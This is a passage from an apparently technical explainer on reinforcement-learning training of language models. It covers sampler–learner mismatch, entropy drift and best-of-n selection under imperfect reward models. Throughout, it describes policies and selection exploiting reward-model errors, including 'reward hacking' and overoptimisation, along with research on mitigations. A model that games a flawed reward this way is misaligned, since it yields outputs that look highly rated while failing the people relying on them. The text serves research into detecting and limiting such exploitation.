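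Renormalisation can remove much of the learning signal as well. If one token has a probability above $p$, top-p keeps only that token, so its renormalised probability is 1 whatever the parameters are, and the gradient is zero. Wang and colleagues found that this happened at 60% of positions when they sampled from a 9-billion-parameter model with $p = 0.95$.

### Why importance ratios repair temperature but not truncation

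A tempered sampler can produce every token, so weighting each draw by $\pi/q_T$ restores the learner's probabilities exactly. At $T = 0.5$, the ratios for A, B and C are 0.77, 1.53 and 4.6. Multiplying them by the sampler's probabilities gives the learner's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expected update with the flawed reward returns to (0.12, −0.24, 0.12). With this correction, training still targets the policy at temperature 1, whereas dividing the learner's logits by $T$ makes the tempered policy the target.

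At $T = 0.5$, a token's ratio is inversely proportional to its probability, so the usual cap of 2 mainly affects rare tokens. In the example, the cap reduces the push towards C from 0.12 to 0.018. This suppresses a reward error, but the cap would equally suppress a rare good answer.

Under truncation, the ratio is the same for every token that the sampler can produce:

$$\frac{\pi(v)}{q_S(v)} = \pi(S) \quad \text{for } v \in S, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{q_S}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{q_S}\, s_\theta\right] = \pi(S)\, \mathbb{E}_{q_S}[s_\theta]$$

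In the top-2 example, $\pi(S)$ is 0.9, and the drift from a constant reward shrinks only from (0.067, 0.033, −0.100) to (0.060, 0.030, −0.090). No other weights would remove the drift either, because any positive weight on A or B lowers the logit of C, and C has no draws to weight.

Using one ratio for the whole output can make the problem worse. In a two-token example from Wang and colleagues, the exact whole-output ratio reverses the drift's effect on the policy's entropy, because it gives more weight to outputs that passed through positions where truncation removed little.

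Developers can avoid the problem by not truncating. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) switched off both top-k and top-p in the training runs for *Stale but Stable*, because their analysis of importance ratios requires the sampler to be able to produce every token the learner can.

The inference software can also record the wrong probability. By default, the widely used vLLM returns log-probabilities from before it applies temperature and truncation. For a truncated sampler, the ratio calculated from them is 1, so the correction does nothing. For a tempered sampler, the ratio is wrong. *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (Pan, 2026) found that it gave different importance weights in short runs.

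### A sign law for entropy

Developers watch a policy's entropy during training because both extremes cause trouble. If entropy collapses, the policy stops trying new answers, and if it explodes, the text degrades. For one prefix, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v).$$

With fresh samples from the full distribution, adding a constant $c$ to every advantage has no average effect on entropy, to first order in the step size. Wang and colleagues work out what it does under a mismatched sampler. The constant moves the logits by $\eta c\,(q - \pi)$ on average, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The derivative of the entropy with respect to the logit of token $v$ is $-u_v$, with $u_v = \pi(v)\,(\log \pi(v) + H)$. The expected change in entropy is therefore

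$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, c\, \delta, \qquad \delta = \mathbb{E}_{q}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u].$$

They call $\delta$ the sharpness gap. (It has nothing to do with the reward error, for which the same letter stood earlier.)

The sign of the gap depends on how the sampler reweights tokens. A sampler is sharper than the policy if the ratio $q(v)/\pi(v)$ never decreases as $\pi(v)$ increases, and flatter if the ratio never increases. Top-k, top-p, min-p and temperatures below 1 are sharper, while temperatures above 1 are flatter. By the theorem, $\delta$ is positive for every sharper sampler and negative for every flatter one. A positive constant therefore lowers entropy under a sharper sampler and raises it under a flatter one, and a negative constant does the reverse. A temperature above 1 followed by truncation is neither sharper nor flatter, so the same constant can raise or lower entropy.

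This is not obvious, because $u_v$ does not always rise with a token's probability. It is negative for moderately unlikely tokens and close to zero for extremely unlikely ones. The proof first shows that the tokens kept by any truncation have a higher average $u$ than the discarded ones, and then that every sharper sampler is a weighted average of truncations.

In the three-output example, a constant reward of 1 changes the entropy at a rate of −0.063 at $T = 0.5$, −0.026 under top-2 sampling and +0.046 at $T = 2$.

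### How group-centred rewards still leave a constant

Subtracting the group mean makes the advantages of a group's outputs sum to zero, which seems to leave no constant for the sign law to act on. But many training objectives add up the loss over tokens and give every token the same weight, so a long output counts for more than a short one. The constant that matters is the average advantage per token, which Wang and colleagues call the net advantage. For outputs with lengths $L_i$, rewards $r_i$ and advantages $A_i$, it is

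$$N = \frac{\sum_i L_i A_i}{\sum_i L_i} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, L)}{\bar L},$$

where the second form assumes the group-mean baseline and $\bar L$ is the mean length. If a correct answer has 100 tokens and a wrong one 300, their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, and the net advantage is −0.25.

The treatment of over-long outputs can change its sign. When an output reaches the length limit without giving an answer, some systems count it as a failure and train on it. Others mask it, which here means that it counts as a zero in the group's mean reward but contributes nothing to the loss. Take a group with a correct answer of 100 tokens, a wrong answer of 100 tokens and an unfinished output of 400 tokens. The mean reward is 1/3, so the advantages are 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. If the unfinished output counts as a failure, the net advantage is

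$$\frac{100 \times \tfrac{2}{3} - 100 \times \tfrac{1}{3} - 400 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{600} = -\frac{1}{6}.$$

If the system masks it, only the first two outputs remain in the sum, and the net advantage is +1/6. With a truncated sampler, masking should therefore lower entropy, and counting failures should raise it.

Besides the net advantage, the gap covariance also contributes to the drift. Failed outputs tend to pass through positions where the policy is less certain and the sharpness gap is larger, so their negative advantages push the policy away from the sampler more strongly than the positive advantages pull it back elsewhere. This effect remains even when $N$ is zero, and adding a constant to a group's advantages does not change it.

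### Measurements on a 2-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen3.5-2B with mathematics problems, groups of eight outputs and right-or-wrong rewards. The main truncated sampler applied top-k with $k = 20$, then top-p with $p = 0.95$. About 30% of outputs reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. The table gives the average change in entropy per step over the first 10 to 15 steps, in thousandths of a nat (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The middle rule counts unfinished outputs as failures but uses a length-weighted baseline, $\sum_i L_i r_i / \sum_i L_i$, which makes $N$ zero.

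| Sampler | Masked | Failed, with $N = 0$ | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution, $T = 1$ | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Truncated | −9.4 | +2.4 | +11.9 |
| Truncated, learner renormalised | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| $T = 0.7$ | −13.5 | +4.3 | +20.3 |
| $T = 1.2$ | +21.5 | −6.6 | −11.6 |

The net advantage was about +0.30 with masking and −0.08 when failures were counted. Under both sharper samplers, masking lowered entropy and counting failures raised it. Under the only flatter sampler, $T = 1.2$, both effects reversed in all three runs. When the sampler and learner matched, the choice between masking and counting failures made little difference.

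The team also tested shifting each group's advantages by different multiples of its net advantage. Entropy changed linearly with $N$ over 21 runs under truncation, but did not change with $N$ under full sampling. Even mild truncation had an effect. With top-p at 0.99 and no top-k, the difference between masking and failing was 28% of its size under the main truncated sampler.

Using exact importance ratios for each token left 98% of that difference, as the formula for truncated ratios predicts when the kept tokens have an average total probability of 0.99. Making four clipped updates on each batch instead of one made the difference seven times as large. Dividing the learner's logits by the temperature reduced the difference to 2% at $T = 0.7$.

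The size of the effect depends on the model. On OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the signs were the same and the calculated drift was similar in size, but entropy changed only about an eighth as much.

### Feedback over 100 steps

The drift changes the policy, and the new policy changes the drift. Wang and colleagues analyse this with a simplified vocabulary in which top-k keeps $k$ equally likely tokens and discards the other $V - k$, which are also equally likely among themselves. If $x$ is the total probability of the discarded tokens, a constant advantage $c$ changes it at the rate

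$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\eta\, c\, \kappa\, x^2 (1 - x), \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{V-k}.$$

When $c$ is positive, the drift fades as $x$ shrinks. When $c$ is negative, $x$ grows faster and faster and reaches one half in a finite time. If $x$ starts at 1%, it stays below 10% for nine tenths of that time, so a run can look healthy for most of the time before it collapses.

The longer runs on the 2B model followed this pattern. Accuracy on held-out problems started at about 46%. Every row except the last uses the main truncated sampler.

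| Rule | Final entropy | Accuracy at step 25 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 4.4–5.5 | 28% | 0% | (stopped at 50) |
| Failed, $N = 0$ | 4.5–6.5 | 56% | 23% | 22% |
| Masked | 0.07 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Failed, gap-weighted baseline | 0.20–0.29 | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Failed, learner renormalised | 0.21–0.26 | 56% | 62% | 69% |
| Failed, $N = 0$, full sampling | 0.22–0.26 | 58% | 66% | 70% |

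Setting $N$ to zero delayed the explosion by 17 or 18 steps but did not prevent it, because the gap covariance remained. The gap-weighted baseline cancels both effects on entropy. It averages the group's rewards, weighting each by its output's length times that output's mean sharpness gap, and recalculates the gaps at every step. Masking avoided the explosion but left the policy with almost no variety.

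High entropy might also cause further increases in entropy without any mismatch, so the team raised the starting entropy from 0.30 to 0.40 by dividing all the logits by 1.2. Entropy then fell back to 0.30 under full sampling, but under truncation it exploded almost 20 steps earlier than before. With top-p alone, at $p = 0.95$, entropy peaked at 1.4 and 1.7 in two runs and then declined. Top-p at this setting can never discard more than 5% of the probability, which limits how much each step can raise entropy.

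### Accuracy on a 9-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues tested whether the drift lowers accuracy in a reasoning model. They started with a 9-billion-parameter model after 20 steps of uncorrected training with truncated sampling, then trained it for ten more steps under different rules, with four runs per rule. In these runs, unfinished outputs counted as failures and long finished answers received lower rewards. The starting model solved 78.7% of 300 held-out problems.

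| Sampler | Rule | Accuracy | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | Uncorrected | 75.3% | +0.215 |
| Truncated | $N = 0$ | 83.5% | +0.016 |
| Truncated | Learner renormalised | 84.2% | +0.035 |
| Full distribution | Uncorrected | 84.0% | +0.007 |
| Full distribution | $N = 0$ | 84.2% | +0.009 |

The gain of 8.2 percentage points from setting $N$ to zero appeared in all four pairs of runs, and accuracy also rose on four public mathematics benchmarks. With full sampling, the same change made no difference on the held-out problems. Some of the gain may be recovery from damage done in the 20 uncorrected steps that preceded all the runs. Ten steps are also too few to rule out a later explosion with $N$ at zero, since the explosion in the smaller model took more than 30 steps to appear.

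All these rewards are verifiable. The sign law holds for any reward, but the net advantage could well have the opposite sign with a learned reward model. Correctness checks produced a negative net advantage when failures counted, because long outputs fail more often. A reward model that favours long answers makes the covariance between reward and length positive. If a 300-token answer gets a rating of 2 and a 100-token answer a rating of 1, the net advantage is +0.25, and truncated sampling should sharpen the policy instead of flattening it. An uncorrected system would then lose variety while learning to write longer answers.

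### How common the mismatch is

Wang and colleagues surveyed 19 training programs, three inference engines and 123 technical reports and public recipes. They excluded entries they had collected because the defaults truncate. Of the remaining sources, 55 disclosed the training sampler, and seven of these (13%) trained with an uncorrected mismatch. Fifty other sources, including most reports on large models, did not disclose the sampler, so the 13% figure applies to public recipes and is weak evidence about commercial training.

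The mismatch often comes from default settings. The ROLL framework samples with a temperature of 0.95, top-p of 0.7 and top-k of 50, but its learner does not divide the logits by the temperature. Megatron-LM's reinforcement-learning code leaves top-k unset, so the inference server uses the value from the model's own configuration file, which is 20 for Qwen3. Several frameworks added corrections only in 2026.

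### A cooler sampler for stale weights

A temperature mismatch can also be useful. Pan deliberately sampled at temperature 0.8 while keeping the learner at 1, to make GRPO training with a rule-based correctness reward more tolerant of stale weights. Each token's importance ratio was calculated from the tempered probabilities and capped at 2. As long as the cap does not bind, training still improves the policy at temperature 1.

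The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for 300 steps. The sampler received new weights only every 96 or 192 steps. The table shows accuracy averaged over the last five evaluations of two runs.

| Sampler temperature | Steps between refreshes | Learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 96 | Standard | 85.7% |
| 0.8 | 96 | Standard | 86.1% |
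| 1.0 | 192 | Standard | 60.5% |
| 0.8 | 192 | Standard | 85.7% |
| 1.0 | 192 | 3/4 of standard | 82.4% |
| 1.0 | 192 | 1/2 of standard | 78.9% |

With the uncooled sampler and 192 steps between refreshes, three runs climbed to about 81% and then collapsed within a few steps of each other, just before the refresh. Cooling the sampler prevented the collapse without slowing learning. Lower learning rates also prevented it but reduced accuracy.

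Pan's explanation is that a cooler sampler mostly draws tokens to which the learner already assigns high probability, and the learner's probabilities for those tokens diverge from the sampler's more slowly. The measured divergence supports this. After 110 steps without a refresh, the divergence between learner and sampler was 0.05 to 0.06 nats per token with cooling and 0.12 to 0.13 without.

Pan predicted from two runs of the 7-billion-parameter model that refreshing every 144 steps would be too late without cooling but soon enough with it. Two further pairs of runs confirmed this. The cooled runs ended at 92% and 93% accuracy and the uncooled runs at 68% and 81%, although one cooled run temporarily lost accuracy late in training.

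Cooling did not stop runs from deteriorating when refreshes were 288 steps apart, whatever the temperature. A temperature of 0.6 gave no more protection than 0.8, and on harder problems with a doubled learning rate, training at 0.6 collapsed sooner than training without cooling. Without importance ratios, three cooled runs ended at 3%, 35% and 29%, even with a refresh every 96 steps. The study covers one family of models and two mathematics datasets, so it does not establish that 0.8 is a good temperature elsewhere.

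### Temperature and the spread of rewards in a group

Temperature also changes how much the rewards differ within a group of outputs, and so how large the update can be. With right-or-wrong rewards, raising the temperature can produce some failures on a problem that the policy almost always solves, creating the difference in rewards that an update requires. On a problem that the policy rarely solves, raising the temperature can remove the few successes.

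Pan provides some indirect evidence of the first case. In one variant, a controller raised or lowered the temperature whenever too few groups contained both right and wrong answers. It chose the direction by sampling two of the 16 prompts in each batch at slightly different temperatures. With a refresh every 96 steps, the temperature stayed at 0.8 at first and later rose to between 1.0 and 1.05, which suggests that warmer sampling produced more mixed groups once the policy had improved. Final accuracy was within one percentage point of the result with a fixed temperature of 0.8. With a refresh every 192 steps, the warmer sampling brought back the collapse, and accuracy ended at 19%. Two prompts per batch give a noisy signal, and the experiment did not measure the spread directly.

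With a learned reward model, it matters which part of the rating spreads out. In the three-output example, the standard deviations are:

| Sampler | True reward | Reward error | Reward model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 0.5$ | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| $T = 1$ | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $T = 2$ | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Top-2 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the spread of the true reward by about a fifth but nearly triples the spread of the error. The error's spread grows this much because the error falls on a rare output. If it fell on a common output, its spread could decrease as the temperature rises. Errors on rare outputs are plausible because a reward model is trained on few comparisons of unusual text. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not help, because it scales the true reward and the error by the same factor.

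## Best-of-n selection at inference

Best-of-n changes which output the user receives but not the policy's weights. Selection does not use the score function, so the expected-score identity does not limit the damage from reward errors. Any error that varies among the $n$ outputs can change which one is selected, even if the error is uncorrelated with the score.

Adding a constant to every rating is still harmless because it does not change their order. Only a constant error is harmless for all possible true rewards, since any error that varies between outputs could reverse the order of two outputs of nearly equal quality. Some varying errors still preserve the order in a particular case. For example, the compressed reward in Razin and colleagues' experiments trained policies slowly but ranked outputs perfectly, so it would always select the best of the n outputs.

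### The winner's distribution

Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw has a rating no higher than that of $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that its rating is strictly lower. All $n$ draws have ratings no higher than that of $y$ with probability $F(y)^n$, and all have lower ratings with probability $F^-(y)^n$. If no two outputs share a rating, $y$ therefore wins with probability

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n,$$

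as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In the three-output example, the reward model puts B lowest, then A, then C. B wins with probability $0.3^n$, A with $0.9^n - 0.3^n$ and C with $1 - 0.9^n$. Only A has a true reward, so the average true reward equals A's probability of winning.

| $n$ | A wins (true reward) | B wins | C wins | Average rating | KL divergence from the policy | $\log n - (n-1)/n$ |
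|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.090 | 0.190 | 1.10 | 0.145 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.008 | 0.344 | 1.34 | 0.445 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.185 | 0.000 | 0.815 | 1.81 | 1.491 | 1.835 |

A second draw helps mainly because it often replaces a B with an A. Once B has almost disappeared, more draws only give C more chances to appear, but the average rating continues to rise.

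Best-of-2 achieves a higher true reward here than the best KL-penalised policy, which reached 0.634. The penalised policy weights outputs by the size of their ratings, so C's inflated rating of 2 makes it more likely than a rating of 1.01 would. Best-of-n uses only the order of the ratings, so it would select C equally often with either one.

### An error that the gradient cannot detect

The one-parameter policy from the discussion of exploitable errors had scores of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for A, B and C. Suppose a reward model rates A correctly, B too low by 2 and C too high by 2. The covariance of the error with the score is

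$$0.3 \times (-2) \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 2 \times 1.5 = 0,$$

so the policy gradient at the current probabilities is exactly right. The ratings are now 1, −2 and 2, which puts the outputs in the same order as in the table. Best-of-16 therefore still picks C 81% of the time.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares best-of-n selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Noise-like errors in the reward can cancel over many training batches, but each best-of-n decision uses only one set of ratings, so the most overrated output has an advantage.

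### How far selection moves the distribution

Researchers often plot the true reward against the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the original policy. For best-of-n, they commonly calculate that divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

To derive the formula, give each output an interval on the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to its probability, and arrange the intervals in order of rating. Drawing an output is then equivalent to drawing a uniform random number $u$ and taking the output whose interval contains it. Best-of-n takes the largest of $n$ such numbers, which has density $n u^{n-1}$. The average of $\log u$ under this density is $-1/n$, so its divergence from the uniform distribution is

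$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(n u^{n-1})\big] = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is the divergence for $u$, but a user sees only the output. Best-of-n favours the upper end of C's interval, which runs from 0.9 to 1, but every number in that interval produces the same output. Merging points in this way cannot increase a KL divergence, so for discrete outputs the formula gives an upper bound. For $n = 2$ in the example, the bound is 0.193 and the exact divergence is 0.145.

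Beirami and colleagues proved this bound after several papers had treated the formula as exact. The difference between the formula and the exact divergence can grow without limit. With two equally likely outputs, the exact divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, however large $n$ becomes, so the formula is unreliable for one-word answers. But if no output has a probability above $p$, the difference is at most $2n(n-1)p$. For long texts such as essays, whose individual probabilities are below one in a billion, the difference is at most about 0.002 at $n = 1{,}000$, so the formula is safe to use.

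### The curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured over-optimisation under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton simulated the true reward with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. Most experiments used a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The reinforcement-learning runs used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

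With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed two different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted separately for each method, and the true reward starts at zero. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gradually and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its own peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models gave better results. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on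 fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" finds that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward model score. At equal scores, the two methods produced much more similar true rewards, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a somewhat higher peak. The paper concludes that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. An explicit KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early, but this result might depend on the training settings.

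Independent noise in the ratings cannot by itself explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$. If the winner's rating is $d$ above the mean, its true reward is on average $d\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)$ above the mean. If both variances are 1, the best of 100 outputs has a rating about 3.5 above the mean and a true reward about 1.8 above it. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a larger $n$ still raises the true reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher ratings even when the extra length no longer helps.

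The researchers acknowledge a limitation of the simulated true reward. The two reward models may share mistakes, and the experiment does not include the gap between what annotators choose and what people actually want.

### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons, a proportion $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, and the selected outputs have a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the original policy, the gain in true reward is at most

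$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The term with $K$ matches the initial rise in the 2022 curves, which is proportional to $\sqrt{K}$. The other term is a ceiling set by the data. Since the divergence of best-of-n grows roughly as $\log n$, the number of candidates worth drawing should grow about in proportion to the number of comparisons. The ceiling rises slowly, by only about 40% when the number of relevant comparisons increases from a thousand to a million.

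To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues simulated the true reward with a 70-billion-parameter model and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest true reward over all values of $n$. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. Returns therefore diminish sharply, but a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms can hardly be distinguished here. With the larger reward models and noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. The theory gives an upper limit on the gain and does not predict how far the true reward falls after the peak.

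Khalaf and colleagues studied the shape of the curve. Let $u$ be an output's percentile in the reward model's ranking, as a number from 0 to 1, and $r^\star(u)$ the true reward at that percentile. Treating $n$ as continuous and differentiating the density $n u^{n-1}$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dn}\,\mathbb{E}[r^\star] = \mathbb{E}\big[r^\star(u)\,\big(\tfrac{1}{n} + \log u\big)\big] = \operatorname{Cov}\big(r^\star(u),\, \log u\big),$$

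where the averages are over the current winners. The second step uses the expected-score identity with $n$ as the parameter. More candidates help as long as a higher ranking still goes with a higher true reward among the outputs that currently win.

As $n$ increases, the expected true reward changes direction at most once if the true reward itself changes direction at most once along the reward model's ranking. Khalaf and colleagues claim this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Adding a fourth output, D, to the example gives a counterexample. D has a probability of 0.001, taken from C, a true reward of 1 and the highest rating. The expected true reward is then 0.72 at $n = 2$, 0.20 at $n = 16$ and 0.63 at $n = 1{,}000$, so it turns twice. Without the condition on the ranking, a decline at moderate $n$ does not show what happens at much larger $n$.

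### Softer selection

The simplest way to limit the harm is to stop at the right $n$, which requires some measurements of the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds the turning point from a sample of outputs with both ratings and true rewards. The true rewards could come from a stronger model that takes too much compute to run on every output.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws $n$ outputs and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$ instead of always taking the highest-rated one. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and very large values of $\lambda$ give ordinary best-of-n. In one synthetic test with 60,000 responses to a single prompt, the ratings were wrong only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection still raised the true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n.

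The benefit may be smaller in other applications. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots from images and instructions. With 75 candidates, no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error, and the paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

### Coverage and pessimistic selection

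Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how much true reward best-of-n loses compared with some better policy $\pi^\star$. Their answer depends on the reward model's root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ over the sampler's outputs, and on a coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right],$$

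where $\pi$ is the policy that generates the candidates. If $\pi^\star$ always gives one particular answer, $C$ is one divided by that answer's probability under $\pi$. For rewards between 0 and $R$, and once $n$ is large enough compared with $C$, the loss is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second term comes from reward errors. An output can be selected only if the policy draws it, so best-of-n can multiply its probability by at most $n$. The mean squared error among selected outputs is therefore at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and the average error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. A constant offset in the ratings increases $\varepsilon$ without affecting the selection, so the bound is tightest after the offset is subtracted.

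Even with the ideal $n$, the bound on best-of-n's loss shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in general. The best guarantee for any selection method is proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. Ignoring the other factors, the two bounds are 0.01 and 0.001 when $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Best-of-n achieves the faster rate if the largest value of the ratio $\pi^\star/\pi$ is bounded, which is a stricter condition than bounding its average.

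The problem is that $n$ controls both how widely the system searches and how strongly it trusts the ratings. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which aims to draw outputs from

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left\{0,\; \frac{r(x,y) - \tau}{\beta}\right\},$$

with the threshold $\tau$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This distribution maximises the average rating minus $\beta$ times the χ²-divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily than the KL divergence does. An output's weight grows only linearly with its rating, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. In practice, the algorithm estimates $\tau$ from $n$ outputs, draws $n$ more, and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight until one succeeds.

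In the three-output example with $\beta = 0.8$, the threshold is 0. The algorithm selects A 75% of the time and C 25%, so the true reward is 0.75, slightly above the best result of best-of-n. Drawing more candidates brings the algorithm closer to these proportions, never past them. A poor choice of $\beta$ still lowers the true reward, which is only 0.43 at $\beta = 0.2$.

With the right $\beta$, the upper bound on the loss is proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, the best possible rate, but the right $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which developers usually do not know. On GSM8K with the learned reward model OASST, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as $n$ increased, while accuracy under the pessimistic method did not fall. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes a related method, Best-of-Tails, which estimates how heavy the upper tail of the ratings is and uses the estimate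 to choose between optimistic and pessimistic selection.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object in *From Curiosity to Caution* that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative, and point out that it seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$. Their alternative, caution, lowers the ratings of individual outputs that look unlike the policy's usual ones. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical outputs. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar outputs, so they subtract a multiple of its squared prediction error from each rating before choosing the output with the highest result.

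The caution experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and OASST as the reward model. The true reward was whether the final answer was correct, so the experiment measures exploitation of a learned reward model directly, without a simulated true reward. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table shows the highest accuracy at any $n$ up to 512, followed by the accuracy at $n = 512$.

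| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution gains 9.6 percentage points over ordinary best-of-n at 512 candidates. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement, but that figure is relative and compares caution's peak accuracy with the reward model's final accuracy. Caution reduces the decline on the two harder datasets, but ignoring the reward model works better, so the method can limit the damage from a bad reward model without making its ratings useful.

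Predicting the reward model's own features gave 81.0% on GSM8K at 512 candidates, whereas predicting those of a randomly initialised network, a standard way to detect novelty, gave at most 74.9% in a separate comparison. Larger predictors fitted the reward model's features more closely but made selection slightly worse, apparently because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar outputs well. In one example, the reward model gave its top rating to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, and applying caution moved it almost to the bottom. Some of the gain may therefore come from favouring the expected format, which would help less on open-ended questions.

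### Temperature, truncation and the candidate pool

Temperature and truncation also determine which candidates best-of-n can choose from. Applying the formula for the winner's distribution to the samplers from the previous section gives these true rewards:

| Sampler | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=4$ | $n=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 0.5$ | 0.783 | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.704 |
| $T = 1$ | 0.600 | 0.720 | 0.648 | 0.185 |
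| $T = 2$ | 0.473 | 0.540 | 0.412 | 0.032 |
| Top-2 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

Lowering the temperature delays the collapse because C appears less often, and top-2 sampling prevents it because C never appears. But the same settings would hide a rare output that deserved its high rating. If the true reward of C really were 2, best-of-16 would earn 1.81 at $T = 1$, 1.30 at $T = 0.5$ and never more than 1 under top-2 sampling. The same trade-off appears in the coverage coefficient for a policy that always answers C, which is 5.2 at $T = 2$, 10 at $T = 1$, 46 at $T = 0.5$ and infinite under top-2 sampling. These figures are calculated for a policy with three outputs, not measured on language models. Aouad and colleagues drew all their candidates at a temperature of 1.

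When candidates are sampled at a temperature other than 1, the KL formula bounds the divergence from that tempered sampler, not from the policy at temperature 1. At $T = 0.5$, the formula gives zero for $n = 1$, but the distribution of a single draw already has a divergence of 0.09 from the policy at temperature 1.

Selection can also expose an error that truncated training left untouched. In the earlier example, training with top-p sampling left C at a probability of 0.064 in the policy's full distribution. If developers then draw 16 candidates without truncation and use the same reward model to choose among them, the user receives C about 65% of the time.

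## Training on best-of-n samples and for best-of-n use

Best-of-$n$ takes $n$ times as much compute per answer as drawing a single output. Developers can avoid the extra compute by fine-tuning the policy on the winning outputs until a single draw resembles the best of $n$. If they intend to keep selecting, they can instead train the policy so that the best of its $n$ outputs is as good as possible. In both cases, the gradient depends on which outputs the reward model selects, so the reward model's errors affect the policy's training.

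### The expected score of the winners

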